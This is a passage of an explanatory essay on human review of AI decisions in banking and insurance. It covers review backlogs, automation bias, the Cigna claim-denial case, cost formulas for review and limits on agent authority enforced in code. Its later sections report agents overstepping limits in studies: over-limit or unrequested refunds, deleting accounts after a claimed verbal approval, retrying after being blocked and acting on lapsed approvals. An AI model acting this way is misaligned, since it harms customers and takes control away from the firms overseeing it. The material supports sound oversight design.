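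Now suppose the firm gives its investigators an AI assistant. They draft faster, and the number of cases reaching the reviewers rises from 760 a day to 900. The reviewers can still handle only 800, so the *review backlog* grows by 100 cases a day. After 20 working days it holds 2,000 cases, and a new one waits about two and a half days. That wait uses up a quarter of an American bank's ten business days and exceeds a British bank's limit for refunding an unauthorised payment.

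If the firm hired 18% more reviewers, it could handle about 947 cases a day, which would bring utilisation back to 95% with 900 cases arriving a day. That would leave capacity for only 47 extra reviews a day, so the old backlog would take more than eight weeks to clear.

It could instead decide that some cases no longer need review before release. If this exempts 30% of cases, arrivals fall to 630 a day. Reviewers then have capacity for 170 extra cases a day and clear the backlog of 2,000 in about 12 working days. The main practical attraction of bounded delegation is that a fairly modest exemption makes a growing queue shrink.

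The 12-day estimate assumes that the exempt cases were as much work as the rest, which is optimistic because a firm would naturally exempt its simplest cases first. If those take half the average time to review, the remaining 630 require as much work as 765 average ones. Spare capacity then falls from 170 average cases a day to 35, and the backlog takes about 57 working days to clear. A firm that plans its staffing by counting cases instead of hours will therefore underestimate how long the backlog will last.

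Reviewers can also stop the backlog from growing by spending 11% less time on each file, which lets them handle all 900 daily arrivals. This is cheaper and can happen without an announcement. The speed figures will look better, and the quality figures may not change at all if the firm doesn't measure what its reviewers miss.

### A backlog of 169,000 alerts

Firms rarely publish the length of their review queues, so some of the best figures come from regulators' enforcement files. One such file concerns Block, the American company behind the payment service Cash App. Like other payment firms, Block uses software to flag transactions that might involve money laundering. An analyst reviews each alert and recommends whether to file a suspicious activity report with the authorities.

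The New York State Department of Financial Services (NYDFS) found in its *Consent Order* (2025) that Block's backlog of alerts grew from about 18,000 in 2018 to more than 169,000 by 2020. NYDFS gives two main causes. Block failed to predict how Cash App's growth would affect the number of alerts and the staff it needed, and it brought in new monitoring tools that generated more alerts. NYDFS does not separate the two effects or say whether the tools used AI. Either way, as in the invented example, new software sent more work to people whose capacity had not kept up.

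Block's procedures gave analysts 60 days after an alert to review it and record a recommendation. By Little's law, analysts would have to clear about 2,800 alerts a day, including weekends, to keep the average wait in a queue of 169,000 to 60 days. In reports from February 2021 to September 2022, the regulator found an average of 129 days between the alert and the report, and more than a year in some cases. The average time before anyone opened a case was 70 days. On those averages, more than half of the delay came before the investigation started, so a tool that only helped analysts investigate faster would have left most of the delay in place.

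NYDFS concluded that the delays allowed potentially illicit activity to continue on the platform. In April 2025 Block agreed to pay $40 million (Bloomberg Law, *Block to Pay New York $40 Million in Cash App Settlement*, 2025). The penalty covered the backlog and other failings, including weak checks on customers' identities.

In the order, the regulator also objected that one of Block's systems produced no alert for a Bitcoin transfer until more than 1% of the receiving wallet's exposure was to wallets connected with terrorism. A higher threshold means fewer alerts and a shorter queue. But the regulator said that any transfer of funds to such wallets is illegal, and that Block had no risk analysis to justify a threshold above zero. A regulator would probably also ask a bank that exempts 30% of its disputes from review how it chose them.

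AI could plausibly shorten a review queue, but comparable public figures for a case where it has are hard to find. Mills describes a possible arrangement in which AI investigates suspicious activity and drafts the report, and an analyst approves the filing. That would shorten the investigation, but it would also send drafts to the approver more quickly. Unless approval also gets faster or the firm drops it for some cases, reports would queue for approval instead.

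### Whether reviewers notice mistakes

*Automation bias* is a reviewer's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the reviewer follows bad advice, for example by approving a refusal the software wrongly recommended. In an error of omission, the reviewer overlooks a problem because the software didn't flag it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers have found both kinds with older automated systems in settings such as aviation, and there is evidence of automation bias with AI, including in medical diagnosis.

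The same report describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. The effect of effort matters most for a compliance team. If approving a file takes one click and rejecting it requires a written explanation, the firm has made it easier to agree with the software. Requiring a short reason for some approvals as well would reduce this difference in effort, but reviews would take longer.

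Experts make these errors too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI. It also describes an experiment in which people who received an algorithm's score made no better decisions than before, and in some conditions the racial disparity in their decisions widened. They had anchored on the score and so reproduced the algorithm's pattern.

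Other evidence points the opposite way. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people connected with the US military academy at West Point with members of the general public, who could all change their answers after seeing advice from an AI. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they followed incorrect advice, and the rate of automation bias was 9% or lower. However, the experiment could detect only errors of commission, so it would not have identified reviewers who never look for what the software missed.

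How much automation bias these experiments find also depends on who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) collected nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited workers from Amazon's online task marketplace, who had no stake in the answer and earned more by finishing quickly. Some of these studies asked them to make judgments such as whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did tasks that resembled their real work, as they did in all four studies that found no bias. The survey suggests that much of the measured bias comes from people who had no incentive to check.

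For a regulated firm this is only partly reassuring. Compliance reviewers know their subject and answer for their decisions, which should make them more careful than anonymous online workers. But a daily target also gives office staff an incentive to finish quickly. Conditions in the review team may therefore matter more than job titles. At Alibaba, too, supervisors who took over late from the AI agent made less effort than those who took over early.

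Reviewers' habits can also change over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* mentions a 2018 study of judges in Kentucky, who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their earlier habits. A firm that measures its reviewers only in the first month after introducing a tool may learn little about how they will use it a year later.

Rejecting good advice has a cost that discussions of human review often leave out. Suppose that 4% of draft decisions are wrong. A reviewer corrects three-quarters of the wrong ones but also mistakenly changes 1% of the right ones. Afterwards about 2% of decisions are wrong, so the review has halved the errors. In general, if e is the error rate of the drafts, c the share of errors the reviewer catches and r the share of correct drafts she spoils, the error rate after review is

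e(1 − c) + (1 − e)r

If the drafts improve until only 1% are wrong and the reviewer works as before, the error rate after review is about 1.2%, because she now creates more errors than she removes. With these numbers, review increases the error rate once fewer than about 1.3% of drafts are wrong.

This calculation treats all errors as equally serious, although a mistaken refusal usually does more harm than a mistaken refund. On the other hand, it assumes that the reviewer stays equally alert as errors become rare, and people probably don't. Language models keep getting better, so a review step that was worth having for the drafts of 2024 may not be worth having for those of 2026. To find out, a firm needs to know how often its reviewers change a decision and how often the change is right.

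A firm also needs to know whether two reviewers would reach the same conclusion about a file. The percentage of files on which they agree can mislead, because two reviewers who each approve 95% of files at random will still agree on 90.5% of them. Researchers therefore often use *Cohen's kappa*, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then divides by the largest value that difference could take. If the two reviewers agree on 92% of files, kappa is (0.92 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or about 0.16, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Such a result would suggest that a customer's outcome depends largely on who reviewed the file. Complaint handlers in the FCA's 2014 exercise were inconsistent in this way, even within one firm.

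### Green's critique of human oversight

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) makes the best-known general argument against relying on human reviewers. It examines 41 policies from around the world that call for people to oversee the algorithms governments use. Green argues that the evidence suggests people can't provide the effective oversight these policies assume, because people struggle to judge how accurate an algorithm's output is and to decide when to override it.

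His second objection is that ineffective oversight can be worse than none. A government agency may adopt a faulty algorithm it would otherwise have rejected, because the promise of a human check gives it a false sense of security. When the algorithm causes harm, the agency and the software's supplier can blame the person who approved the output, though that person may have had little chance of noticing the fault.

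Green proposes *institutional oversight* instead. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the human oversight it plans will work. The public could then review that justification before the agency starts using the algorithm.

The experiments with experts are a partial reply. If much of the measured bias comes from online workers with no reason to care, Green's evidence is less relevant to trained staff who do the same job every day. One could also argue that discretion has value that accuracy scores don't measure, because a person can listen to a customer and depart from a rule that plainly doesn't fit. Green accepts that discretion matters, but doubts that asking someone to oversee an algorithm is enough to preserve it.

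The stronger part of Green's case concerns working conditions. Quoted in *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* (Hindi, 2025), he observes that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review. Experiments usually give participants as long as they like, or at least enough time to read the question. A reviewer with 2,000 cases waiting doesn't have that much time, however expert she is.

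Unlike a government agency, a bank doesn't need public approval for its procedures, and a dissatisfied customer may be able to move her account, which she can't do with a tax office. But the demand for evidence applies to private firms too. A firm that tells its regulator that a person checks every refusal should be able to say how many refusals the reviewer changed last month and how many errors the reviewer missed.

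### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

The reviewers in the case of Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, were experts doing their own job. In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*. Many states require an insurer to have one of its doctors review a claim before refusing to pay on medical grounds.

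Cigna used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", to check claims against a list of tests and treatments and the illnesses for which the company accepted each one. The system could automatically approve claims that matched the list, and the rest went to Cigna's medical directors for refusal. Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that they signed these refusals in batches without opening the patient's file. One said that signing 50 took ten seconds.

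Internal records showed that over two months in 2022 the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Cigna avoided a backlog by keeping reviews this short. At five minutes per claim, the same refusals would have taken 25,000 hours, the full-time work of roughly 75 doctors for the two months. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, said that reviewing each refusal by hand would mean hiring many more medical directors.

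The reason was financial. An ordinary refusal could cost a few hundred dollars to process, about as much as many of the tests, so Cigna had often found it cheaper to pay the claim. PxDx made refusals cheap to process. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list and estimated that this would lead it to refuse more than 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid, saving about $2.4 million. The saving of roughly $135 per refusal would not have covered a normal review.

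Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, received one of these refusals for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, although the test was meant to find out whether he had one. An independent doctor from outside Cigna then read the medical record, found the test necessary and reversed the decision seven months after the test, and Cigna paid. This single case doesn't show how often reviewers disagree.

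Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal against a PxDx refusal. At that rate, 285,000 of the 300,000 refusals would go unchallenged, so a firm could not use its appeals to estimate how many of its refusals were wrong. ProPublica did not report an error rate, and many of the refusals may have been correct under Cigna's policies.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that nobody was denied care because the reviews took place after treatment. In a later court filing, *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the company called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It said its medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a refusal, and that they could rely on policies already based on medical evidence.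 In its formal answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

This is a serious defence. If the only issue is whether a diagnosis code appears on a list, a doctor adds little by reviewing it for five minutes, because the medical judgement went into writing the list. But then the doctor's signature is a formality, and according to the plaintiffs, their Cigna insurance plans promised that a medical director would determine medical necessity.

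Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. Judge Dale Drozd allowed part of the case to continue in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Cigna had argued that its doctors complied with the plans because they were the ones using PxDx. The judge rejected a reading of the plans under which software could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025).

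California law also allows only a licensed doctor, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues, to refuse a request on grounds of medical necessity. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California found that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged a breach. It reasoned that if the doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds per request, they could not even have overseen the algorithm. At this stage a judge must take the plaintiffs' allegations as true, so the ruling doesn't establish that the reviews were that short or that Cigna broke the law.

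The judge dismissed the plaintiffs' claim for the unpaid benefits because they had not identified terms in their plans that entitled them to the money. Three of the six plaintiffs could not challenge the use of PxDx, because Cigna produced evidence that their refusals hadn't gone through it and they had no evidence to the contrary.

The case has moved slowly since then. A fourth plaintiff left in August 2026 under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), so two remained. Later that month, the parties reported in *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. They proposed arguing whether the two can represent a larger class of patients from October 2026 to March 2027. The existing timetable set the trial for November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

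PxDx predates language models by years, but its division of work resembles a common proposal for AI agents. The software approves straightforward claims alone, and a person must agree to every refusal. This is sensible, but it protects the customer only if the person has the time, information and authority to disagree. Requiring a human signature on each refusal does not guarantee any of these.

### When a person's check is worth the wait

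Manual review still has advantages, the greatest of which is in unusual cases, because whoever writes the rules for a queue can't foresee everything that customers will tell the firm. Suppose the woman in Ohio mentions that a carer sometimes does her shopping. The rules might flag only a payment that doesn't fit her habits. A reviewer who reads the whole file may suspect that someone close to her is misusing the card, a problem that a refund alone won't solve. A current language model might well notice the remark too, but someone still has to decide what the bank should do, and the woman may need to hear about it from a person.

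Reviewing decisions before release also lets the firm correct a wrong refusal without the customer having to appeal, which she might never do. ProPublica's sources said that many patients pay the bill rather than go through the trouble of appealing. If the firm finds the error later in a sample, these patients benefit only if it goes back and repays them. A later correction also doesn't help a patient who needs a prescription this week. Where customers rarely complain and late correction does little good, checking before release is worth more than the number of errors caught would suggest.

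A person can also answer for a decision in a way that software can't. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* sets out two conditions for meaningful human control: the system's behaviour must respond to people's reasons, and it must be traceable to a person who understood it and could influence it. A reviewer who has read the file and written down her reasons meets the second condition. If a doctor signs 50 refusals in ten seconds, that condition isn't met even though his name is on the letter, and it would be fairer to hold whoever designed the process responsible.

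AI agents make this kind of responsibility harder to maintain. According to the same work, the usual models of oversight are based on software that gives a person one output to judge. But an agent may search several accounts, choose which records to open and dismiss one explanation before it proposes a refund. A reviewer who sees only the proposal can't tell whether the agent looked in the right places. To review its work properly, she needs a record of those steps, and the time it takes to read again reduces the number of cases she can handle.

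Finally, careful reviewers produce information that a firm can't easily get otherwise. If they record each change and the reason for it, the firm may find that they almost never alter refunds of duplicate fees but often alter refusals that involve a family member. The refunds would then be reasonable candidates for release without review, while the refusals would still need it. These records are only useful if reviewers had a real opportunity to disagree. An approval rate of 99.9% could mean that the drafts are excellent or that nobody is reading them. A firm can find out which by having a second person examine a few hundred approved files without seeing the first decision.

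## Setting the limits within which an agent may decide

If a bank's reviewers almost never change refunds of duplicate fees, the bank has good reason to let an agent make those refunds without review. It then has to define these cases precisely enough for software to recognise them, and decide how much harm it will risk when the agent gets one wrong. A single decision limit is rarely enough for both. For example, a £100 cap stops the agent from making large payments but still lets it refuse £60 to a customer who needs the money for food.

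### Kinds of limit

A limit on the amount of money is the most familiar kind and the easiest to check, but it usually counts only money leaving the bank. An agent that wrongly refuses a £5,000 claim pays out nothing, so a cap on payments does not stop it. Suspending an account also costs the bank nothing that day, although the customer may miss her rent. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) proposes that firms score such actions on a separate severity scale, so that the same ceiling framework covers them.

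Limits by case type work better when they list the cases the agent may decide, because a list of forbidden cases leaves the agent free to decide any case the bank failed to foresee. The bank should also determine the case type from its own records where it can. For example, the ledger shows whether a customer was charged two identical fees on the same day. But whether a customer is reporting fraud depends on how someone interprets the conversation, and if the agent does the interpreting, it partly decides the extent of its own authority.

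A limit of this kind can also control where money goes. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a simulated retail service in which a check on the order records allows refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card. A dishonest customer who had not paid through PayPal demanded a refund there and threatened to complain. The agent refused and escalated the case.

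Direction means whether the agent grants a request or refuses it. Mistaken refusals usually do more harm, and *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) shows mathematically that when one kind of mistake is worse than another, a single threshold for sending cases to a reviewer can't suit both. But the bank has to define "granting" carefully. An agent that offers £25 against a £40 claim has refused £15. A payment holiday may add interest, and a higher credit limit may hurt someone already in debt. It would be safer to let the agent grant a request only in full, and only when doing so can't leave the customer worse off.

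Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, treat reversibility as a property of the action, regardless of who authorises it, so a team leader's signature doesn't make a payment easier to recover. They separate drafts and pending records, which are easy to undo, from payments and final submissions. A bank can use this distinction by having the agent create a pending refund that goes out in the evening, which leaves a few hours to cancel it. Cancelling is no longer easy, though, once the agent has told the customer that the money is coming.

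Some limits depend on the customer's circumstances. The bank may have a note that a customer was recently bereaved, and ordinary code can check for that note before the agent acts. If signs of vulnerability appear only in the conversation, a model has to detect them, which makes the limit less dependable. Sending every vulnerable customer to a person can also do harm, for example by making someone who is plainly owed a £40 refund wait in a long queue. A bank could let the agent grant vulnerable customers' simple requests at once, reserve every refusal for a person, and still offer these customers someone to talk to.

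Another common design lets the agent decide when it is confident and escalate when it isn't. This depends on *calibration*, meaning that when the agent reports 95% confidence, it should be right about 95% of the time. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) warns that raising the confidence threshold may not reduce the risk in the decisions that remain automatic unless confidence is suitably related to loss. A threshold can also stop working when a supplier changes the model. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) describes a credit experiment in which a routine update moved an applicant's score by only 0.0092, which was enough to cross the threshold for a loan.

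Fraudsters can gain money by learning what raises an agent's confidence. Aldridge and Krawciw would therefore stop a fraud-screening agent based on a signal inside the model, which customers never see, rather than the score the agent reports. It seems safest to use confidence only to take authority away. An agent can refer a decision on a £40 refund to a person when its confidence is low, but high confidence should never let it exceed its other limits. How well agents recognise the cases they should escalate needs to be measured separately.

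Finally, a firm can limit totals per customer and per day. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) shows how a cap on single payments fails without these limits. In one test, the software stopped a $500 refund because it exceeded the agent's remaining allowance, but it allowed ten $50 coupons because each was below the cap on single payments. Chen then tightened the rules to close the gap. An agent can split a payment this way without bad intent, for example when a persistent customer keeps asking for one more goodwill credit.

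### A ceiling that ignores the agent's confidence

A customer who is annoyed about a fee might write that she is "done with this card" when she wants the fee removed. An agent that is 99% confident she wants to close her account might then close it. A confidence threshold would not prevent this mistake, because the agent's confidence is so high.

Aldridge and Krawciw call their answer to this problem *bounded action authority*. Each action *a* has a consequence v(a), such as the size of a refund or a score on the severity scale. The agent may carry out the action alone only if

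v(a) ≤ κ

where κ is a ceiling that the firm fixes in advance for that agent and setting. Confidence does not appear in the condition. If closing an account scores above the ceiling, the request goes to a person however sure the agent is. Aldridge and Krawciw reject both automatic refusal and automatic execution for cases above the ceiling, since either could harm the customer.

The ceiling limits the bank's loss on each decision, even if the bank has badly misjudged the agent's reliability. With a limit of £100, a wrong refund costs at most £100, however often the agent errs. If the bank relied on a confidence threshold alone, one mistake could cost as much as the largest sum any customer asked for. Aldridge and Krawciw would set the ceiling, κ, lower for unsupervised agents and for actions that are hard to undo.

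They add a second ceiling, on the total over a rolling period such as a day. If the total exceeds it, the agent stops deciding alone until someone has investigated. They would also combine the totals of agents that use the same underlying model, because one change by the supplier could affect all of them at once.

Neither ceiling covers harm caused by what an agent tells customers unless the firm defines consequences broadly. In November 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who had lost a family member, that a bereavement discount was available retroactively. The chatbot linked to the airline's policy page, which contradicted this. Moffatt bought full-fare tickets, the airline refused the discount, and a tribunal in British Columbia later awarded Moffatt 812 Canadian dollars. The chatbot had made no payment and changed no record. Aldridge and Krawciw therefore extend v(a) to include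 what customers might foreseeably do because of a statement. That is much harder to calculate than the size of a refund, so a bank may prefer to have its agent quote approved text on subjects where its statements could have such effects.

Aldridge and Krawciw simulated other parts of their framework, but not these ceilings. The protection follows from arithmetic if the firm measures consequences properly and the software enforces the ceilings.

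### When a review is worth its cost

The ceiling still needs a value. One way to find it is to compare the cost of a manual compliance review with the losses that the review prevents. For a given kind of case, let

- p be the agent's error rate,
- r the share of its errors that a reviewer catches,
- L the loss from one error, and
- c the cost of one review, including the delay.

(The letters r and c had other meanings in the formula for errors that reviewers introduce.)

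Without review, the expected loss per case is pL. With review, the firm pays c, and the errors that the reviewer misses still cost p(1 − r)L. Review is therefore worthwhile when

pL > c + p(1 − r)L

which simplifies to

p × r × L > c

Suppose a British bank's AI agent is wrong in 2% of cases and reviewers catch 60% of its errors. Each review costs £5 for twelve minutes of the reviewer's time and £1 for the delay, or £6 in total. If a wrong decision causes a loss of L, each review prevents an average loss of 1.2% of L, so it breaks even when L is £6 / 0.012, or £500.

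Reviewing a £40 fee refund costs £6 and prevents an average loss of 48p. The review would pay for itself only if the agent were wrong at least a quarter of the time. Now suppose a customer who has lost her job asks the bank to write off £5,000 of debt, and the agent proposes to refuse. A review still costs £6 but prevents an average loss of £60. The bank could justify skipping it on these grounds only if the agent's error rate fell below 0.2%. The case for review is stronger still because a wrong refusal could also lead to default, extra charges and illness.

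The break-even figure moves a lot when the inputs change:

| Situation | p | r | c | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 2% | 60% | £6 | £500 |
| A long queue makes delay more costly | 2% | 60% | £12 | £1,000 |
| A more accurate agent | 0.5% | 60% | £6 | £2,000 |
| Hurried reviewers who miss most errors | 2% | 10% | £6 | £3,000 |

Both a better agent and poor reviewing raise the break-even loss. A bank that looked only at that figure might welcome being able to exempt more cases when it should be fixing its reviews.

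The calculation assumes that the bank knows p and r, that both are the same for every case of that kind, and that errors are unrelated. It also assumes that reviewers never change a correct decision to a wrong one. If they do this to 1% of correct decisions, at the same loss per mistake, the average benefit of a review falls from 1.2% of L to about 0.2%, and the break-even loss rises from £500 to roughly £2,700. A bank that hasn't measured its reviewers' mistakes could therefore set this limit wrong by a factor of five.

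*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, a paper on software that reads documents, derives the same rule in different notation. A person should check an item when q < 1 − r_H − c/L, where q is the probability that the item is correct and r_H is the probability that it is still wrong after review. Substituting 1 − p for q and p(1 − r) for r_H gives the rule above.

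*Queue & AI* (2026) includes delay in the cost of a reviewer's time, because the longer she spends on one draft, the longer every other case waits. She should therefore review only drafts whose risk of error exceeds a threshold. But the threshold also affects the length of the queue, so the bank has to work out the two together. A bank that calculated c during a quiet month would send too many cases to review in a busy one.

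A firm may also have more worthwhile reviews than its reviewers can complete. In that case, according to *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, it should first review the cases with the largest expected savings, which here means ranking them by prL − c. Each additional reviewer then prevents less loss than the one before. Inaccurate estimates of error make the ranking less reliable.

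*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* considers an agent whose actions are all alike. If errors don't affect one another, the cheapest policy is to review everything or nothing, depending on whether the expected harm from an unreviewed action exceeds the cost of a review. If errors spread, partial review can be cheapest. The work describes this with

T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

where a is the share of actions that the agent takes without review, T the expected cost per action, h the expected harm from an unreviewed action and β the strength of the spread. When h is below c, the best share is (c − h)/(2βh), up to a maximum of 1. In the examples given, that is 78% if harm is about a third of the review cost, but only 8% if harm is four-fifths of it.

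Refunding one customer's fee hardly affects other customers' refunds, so β should be near zero for refunds. Insurance claims may be different, because an agent that writes a wrong note in a customer's file in March could rely on that note when it assesses her next claim in June.

### What the rule leaves out

The break-even rule doesn't account for customers' rights. If the law entitles a customer to a proper investigation or a decision by a person, the bank can't deny her one because it would cost £6 and prevent a loss of only 48p. The rule applies only to the cases that remain after the bank has met its legal duties. It also adds the customer's losses to the bank's, giving both equal weight. A bank that counted only its own money would value many wrong refusals at zero, or even as a gain.

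An average error rate can hide large differences between groups. If an agent is wrong for 1% of nine-tenths of customers and 11% of the other tenth, its average error rate is 2%. For that tenth, the break-even loss is about £91, not £500. If a customer in that group would lose £300 through a mistaken refusal, her case would go unreviewed under the general £500 limit, even though a review would be well worth its cost.

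Aldridge and Krawciw simulate a similar problem in fraud screening. In their simulation, the software still declined 12.5% of payments after retraining, and fraud losses barely changed. But the share of legitimate customers it wrongly declined rose from 11% to 25% in one group and fell to 5% in the other. A bank that monitored only total declines and losses would have missed this change. It should estimate p separately for each group it can identify and set the limit according to the group served worst, though this is difficult where it holds no data on a characteristic such as disability.

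The rule also applies to each case separately, so it works badly when many errors occur at once. For example, suppose a bank's agent makes 3,000 refunds of £40 a day, and a faulty update makes 10% of them wrong, costing the bank £12,000 a day. Even at this error rate, reviewing one refund costs £6 and prevents an average loss of £2.40. Reviewing all 3,000 would cost £18,000 a day to prevent £7,200 of losses. The bank needs to find the fault and fix it once, but the formula doesn't account for this option.

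A daily cap on refunds can create an opportunity to catch a fault. If the agent must pause after £60,000 of refunds while someone checks a sample, the fault would cost £6,000 before the check. A sample of 100 refunds would contain about ten wrong ones, compared with the usual two. With no cap or checks, the same fault would cost £120,000 if nobody noticed it for ten days.

The pause matters more here than the size of the cap. A cap of £150,000, safely above the normal daily total of £120,000, would stop refunds if an update doubled their number, but not if it sent the same total to the wrong 300 people. The cap would still limit how much could be paid out in a day. Pausing every day delays customers who are owed money, so a bank might use a tight cap after any change to the model or its instructions and a looser one once the samples look normal.

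### Enforcing limits outside the model

The simplest way to limit an agent is to write the limit in its instructions, such as "Do not refund more than $500." A language model usually follows such an instruction, but is not guaranteed to. Ordinary code between the agent and the payment system can reject any refund above the limit, even when the model's own reasoning or a customer's messages have led it to request one.

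*Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Stettler, Girardet and colleagues, 2026) tested the difference with six language models. Someone asked an agent whose role had a $500 limit for an immediate refund of $1,200. The agent was supposed to escalate the request and pay nothing. The researchers ran 60 trials of each arrangement, using simulated company systems.

When the agent could use every tool directly and had only hints in the tools' descriptions as guidance, a refund went through in 54 trials. Specialist agents with their own written instructions did far better, handling the request correctly in 57 trials, but nothing outside the model would have stopped them from paying the full $1,200. When separate software enforced the ceiling, no refund exceeded $500.

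In nine of those last 60 trials, the agent paid a $500 refund that nobody had asked for. The payment was within the ceiling, so the code allowed it. In three more trials the escalation was incomplete, so agents with the enforced ceiling handled only 48 cases correctly, fewer than the specialists without one. The ceiling limited the damage from bad judgement without improving the judgement, so a firm also needs good instructions. The test also provides little evidence of how robust the block is, since agents tried to exceed the limit only once in the 60 trials.

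The same researchers also tested whether agents followed steps in the required order. After a service failure, the company's policy required the agent to open a ticket, then offer a free extension, then a credit, and to pay a refund only if the customer declined both. Agents with direct access to the tools and a copy of the policy paid too early in 9 of 30 trials. When code checked that the earlier steps were complete, no agent paid too early. The code blocked attempts to do so in eight trials, and in six of these the agent went back and completed the refund properly.

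Stettler and colleagues work for Skilder, whose product they tested, but their results don't favour the product over simpler software. In the test of steps, a plain check in front of the tools led to 27 successes out of 30, compared with 24 for the enforced version of Skilder. The models tested included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Stronger models have appeared since and would probably issue fewer unwanted refunds, but the reason for putting the ceiling in code doesn't depend on how often models issue them.

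Narrow system permissions remove an option altogether. In another experiment, someone told the agents that a manager had verbally approved the urgent deletion of some user accounts. Agents with access to administrator tools carried out a destructive action in 23 of 60 trials, while agents confined to a support role did so in none. A bank could likewise give its agent a login that lets it refund an existing fee but not add a payee, change an address or alter its own limit.

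*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes a design in which an agent that passes work to another can pass on part of its authority but never add to it. An agent at the end of a chain may do only what every earlier link was also permitted to do. Besides allowing or blocking an action, the software could pause it, escalate it, change its details, postpone it or reverse it, or narrow the agent's authority.

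The code must classify an action by its effect, because names can mislead. A tool called "archive account" might permanently erase the account when the agent selects a certain setting. Chen sorts actions into seven classes: reading data, adding a record, changing one, destroying one, making a small payment, making a large one, and committing the firm to an outside party. The software assigns the class from facts such as the amount and whether anyone can undo the change, not from the agent's description of the action. In one test, a deletion disguised as archiving received the same class as an ordinary deletion, and the software stopped it.

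Human approvals can go wrong in a similar way. For example, a team leader might approve a £600 refund to a customer's current account, but the agent sends it somewhere else, or the customer withdraws her claim before the payment goes out. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, examined 17 published and since repaired security faults in three agent products. In 12, the approval did not cover what the software went on to do. In the other five, the approval remained in force after the facts behind it had changed.

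Santos-Grueiro proposes tying the approval to the exact effect and checking it at the moment of the change. For the refund, the approval would name the customer, the amount and the receiving account, expire after a short time and work only once. In tests with LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, this check blocked 28 changes that LangChain's ordinary route had made without authority. It added less than a millisecond on average to operations lasting about 50 milliseconds, so speed is a weak reason to omit it.

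Firms also can't rely on agents to notice that an approval has lapsed. Without an alert, each of the five models in Santos-Grueiro's study usually went ahead without authority, even when it could have looked up the change. Timely notices prevented nearly all unauthorized actions by the stronger models, but fewer by the others.

An agent may keep trying even after the code blocks it. In Chen's trials on a live database, agents made between 1 and 2.4 further attempts on average after first being blocked, depending on the model and the task. Firms should therefore limit attempts as well as payments. Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, recommend writing down in advance when an agent must stop, for example after a maximum number of tries or at a deadline.

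### Published schemes and what has been tested

Several researchers have proposed general tables for deciding how much authority an agent should have. Arora and colleagues sort actions into those the agent may take alone, those it may only propose and those it may never take. Han arranges financial tasks in four steps: assist, recommend, act with approval and act autonomously. In *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift*, Sisodia (2026) compares the consequences of a decision with how well someone can check it independently.

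| Scheme | How it divides authority | A refund of a duplicate £40 fee | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | Three tiers: alone, propose only, never | Alone | Consultation with two practitioners and two worked examples |
| Han | Four levels, set out by financial task | Act autonomously | Four studies of whether firms can reproduce past decisions; none of the limits |
| Safin and Balta | Five levels of human involvement, combined with five levels of what the software can reach | A person observes; the refund stays pending at first | Two worked examples from the public sector |
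| Sisodia | Consequence and reversibility, combined with strength of checking | "Bounded execution", meaning automatic within strict limits | A review of other research |
| Chen | Seven classes of effect, with a shared allowance for the riskier ones | Small payment | Simulations, replayed agent records and live database trials |

(The third column applies each scheme to the example.)

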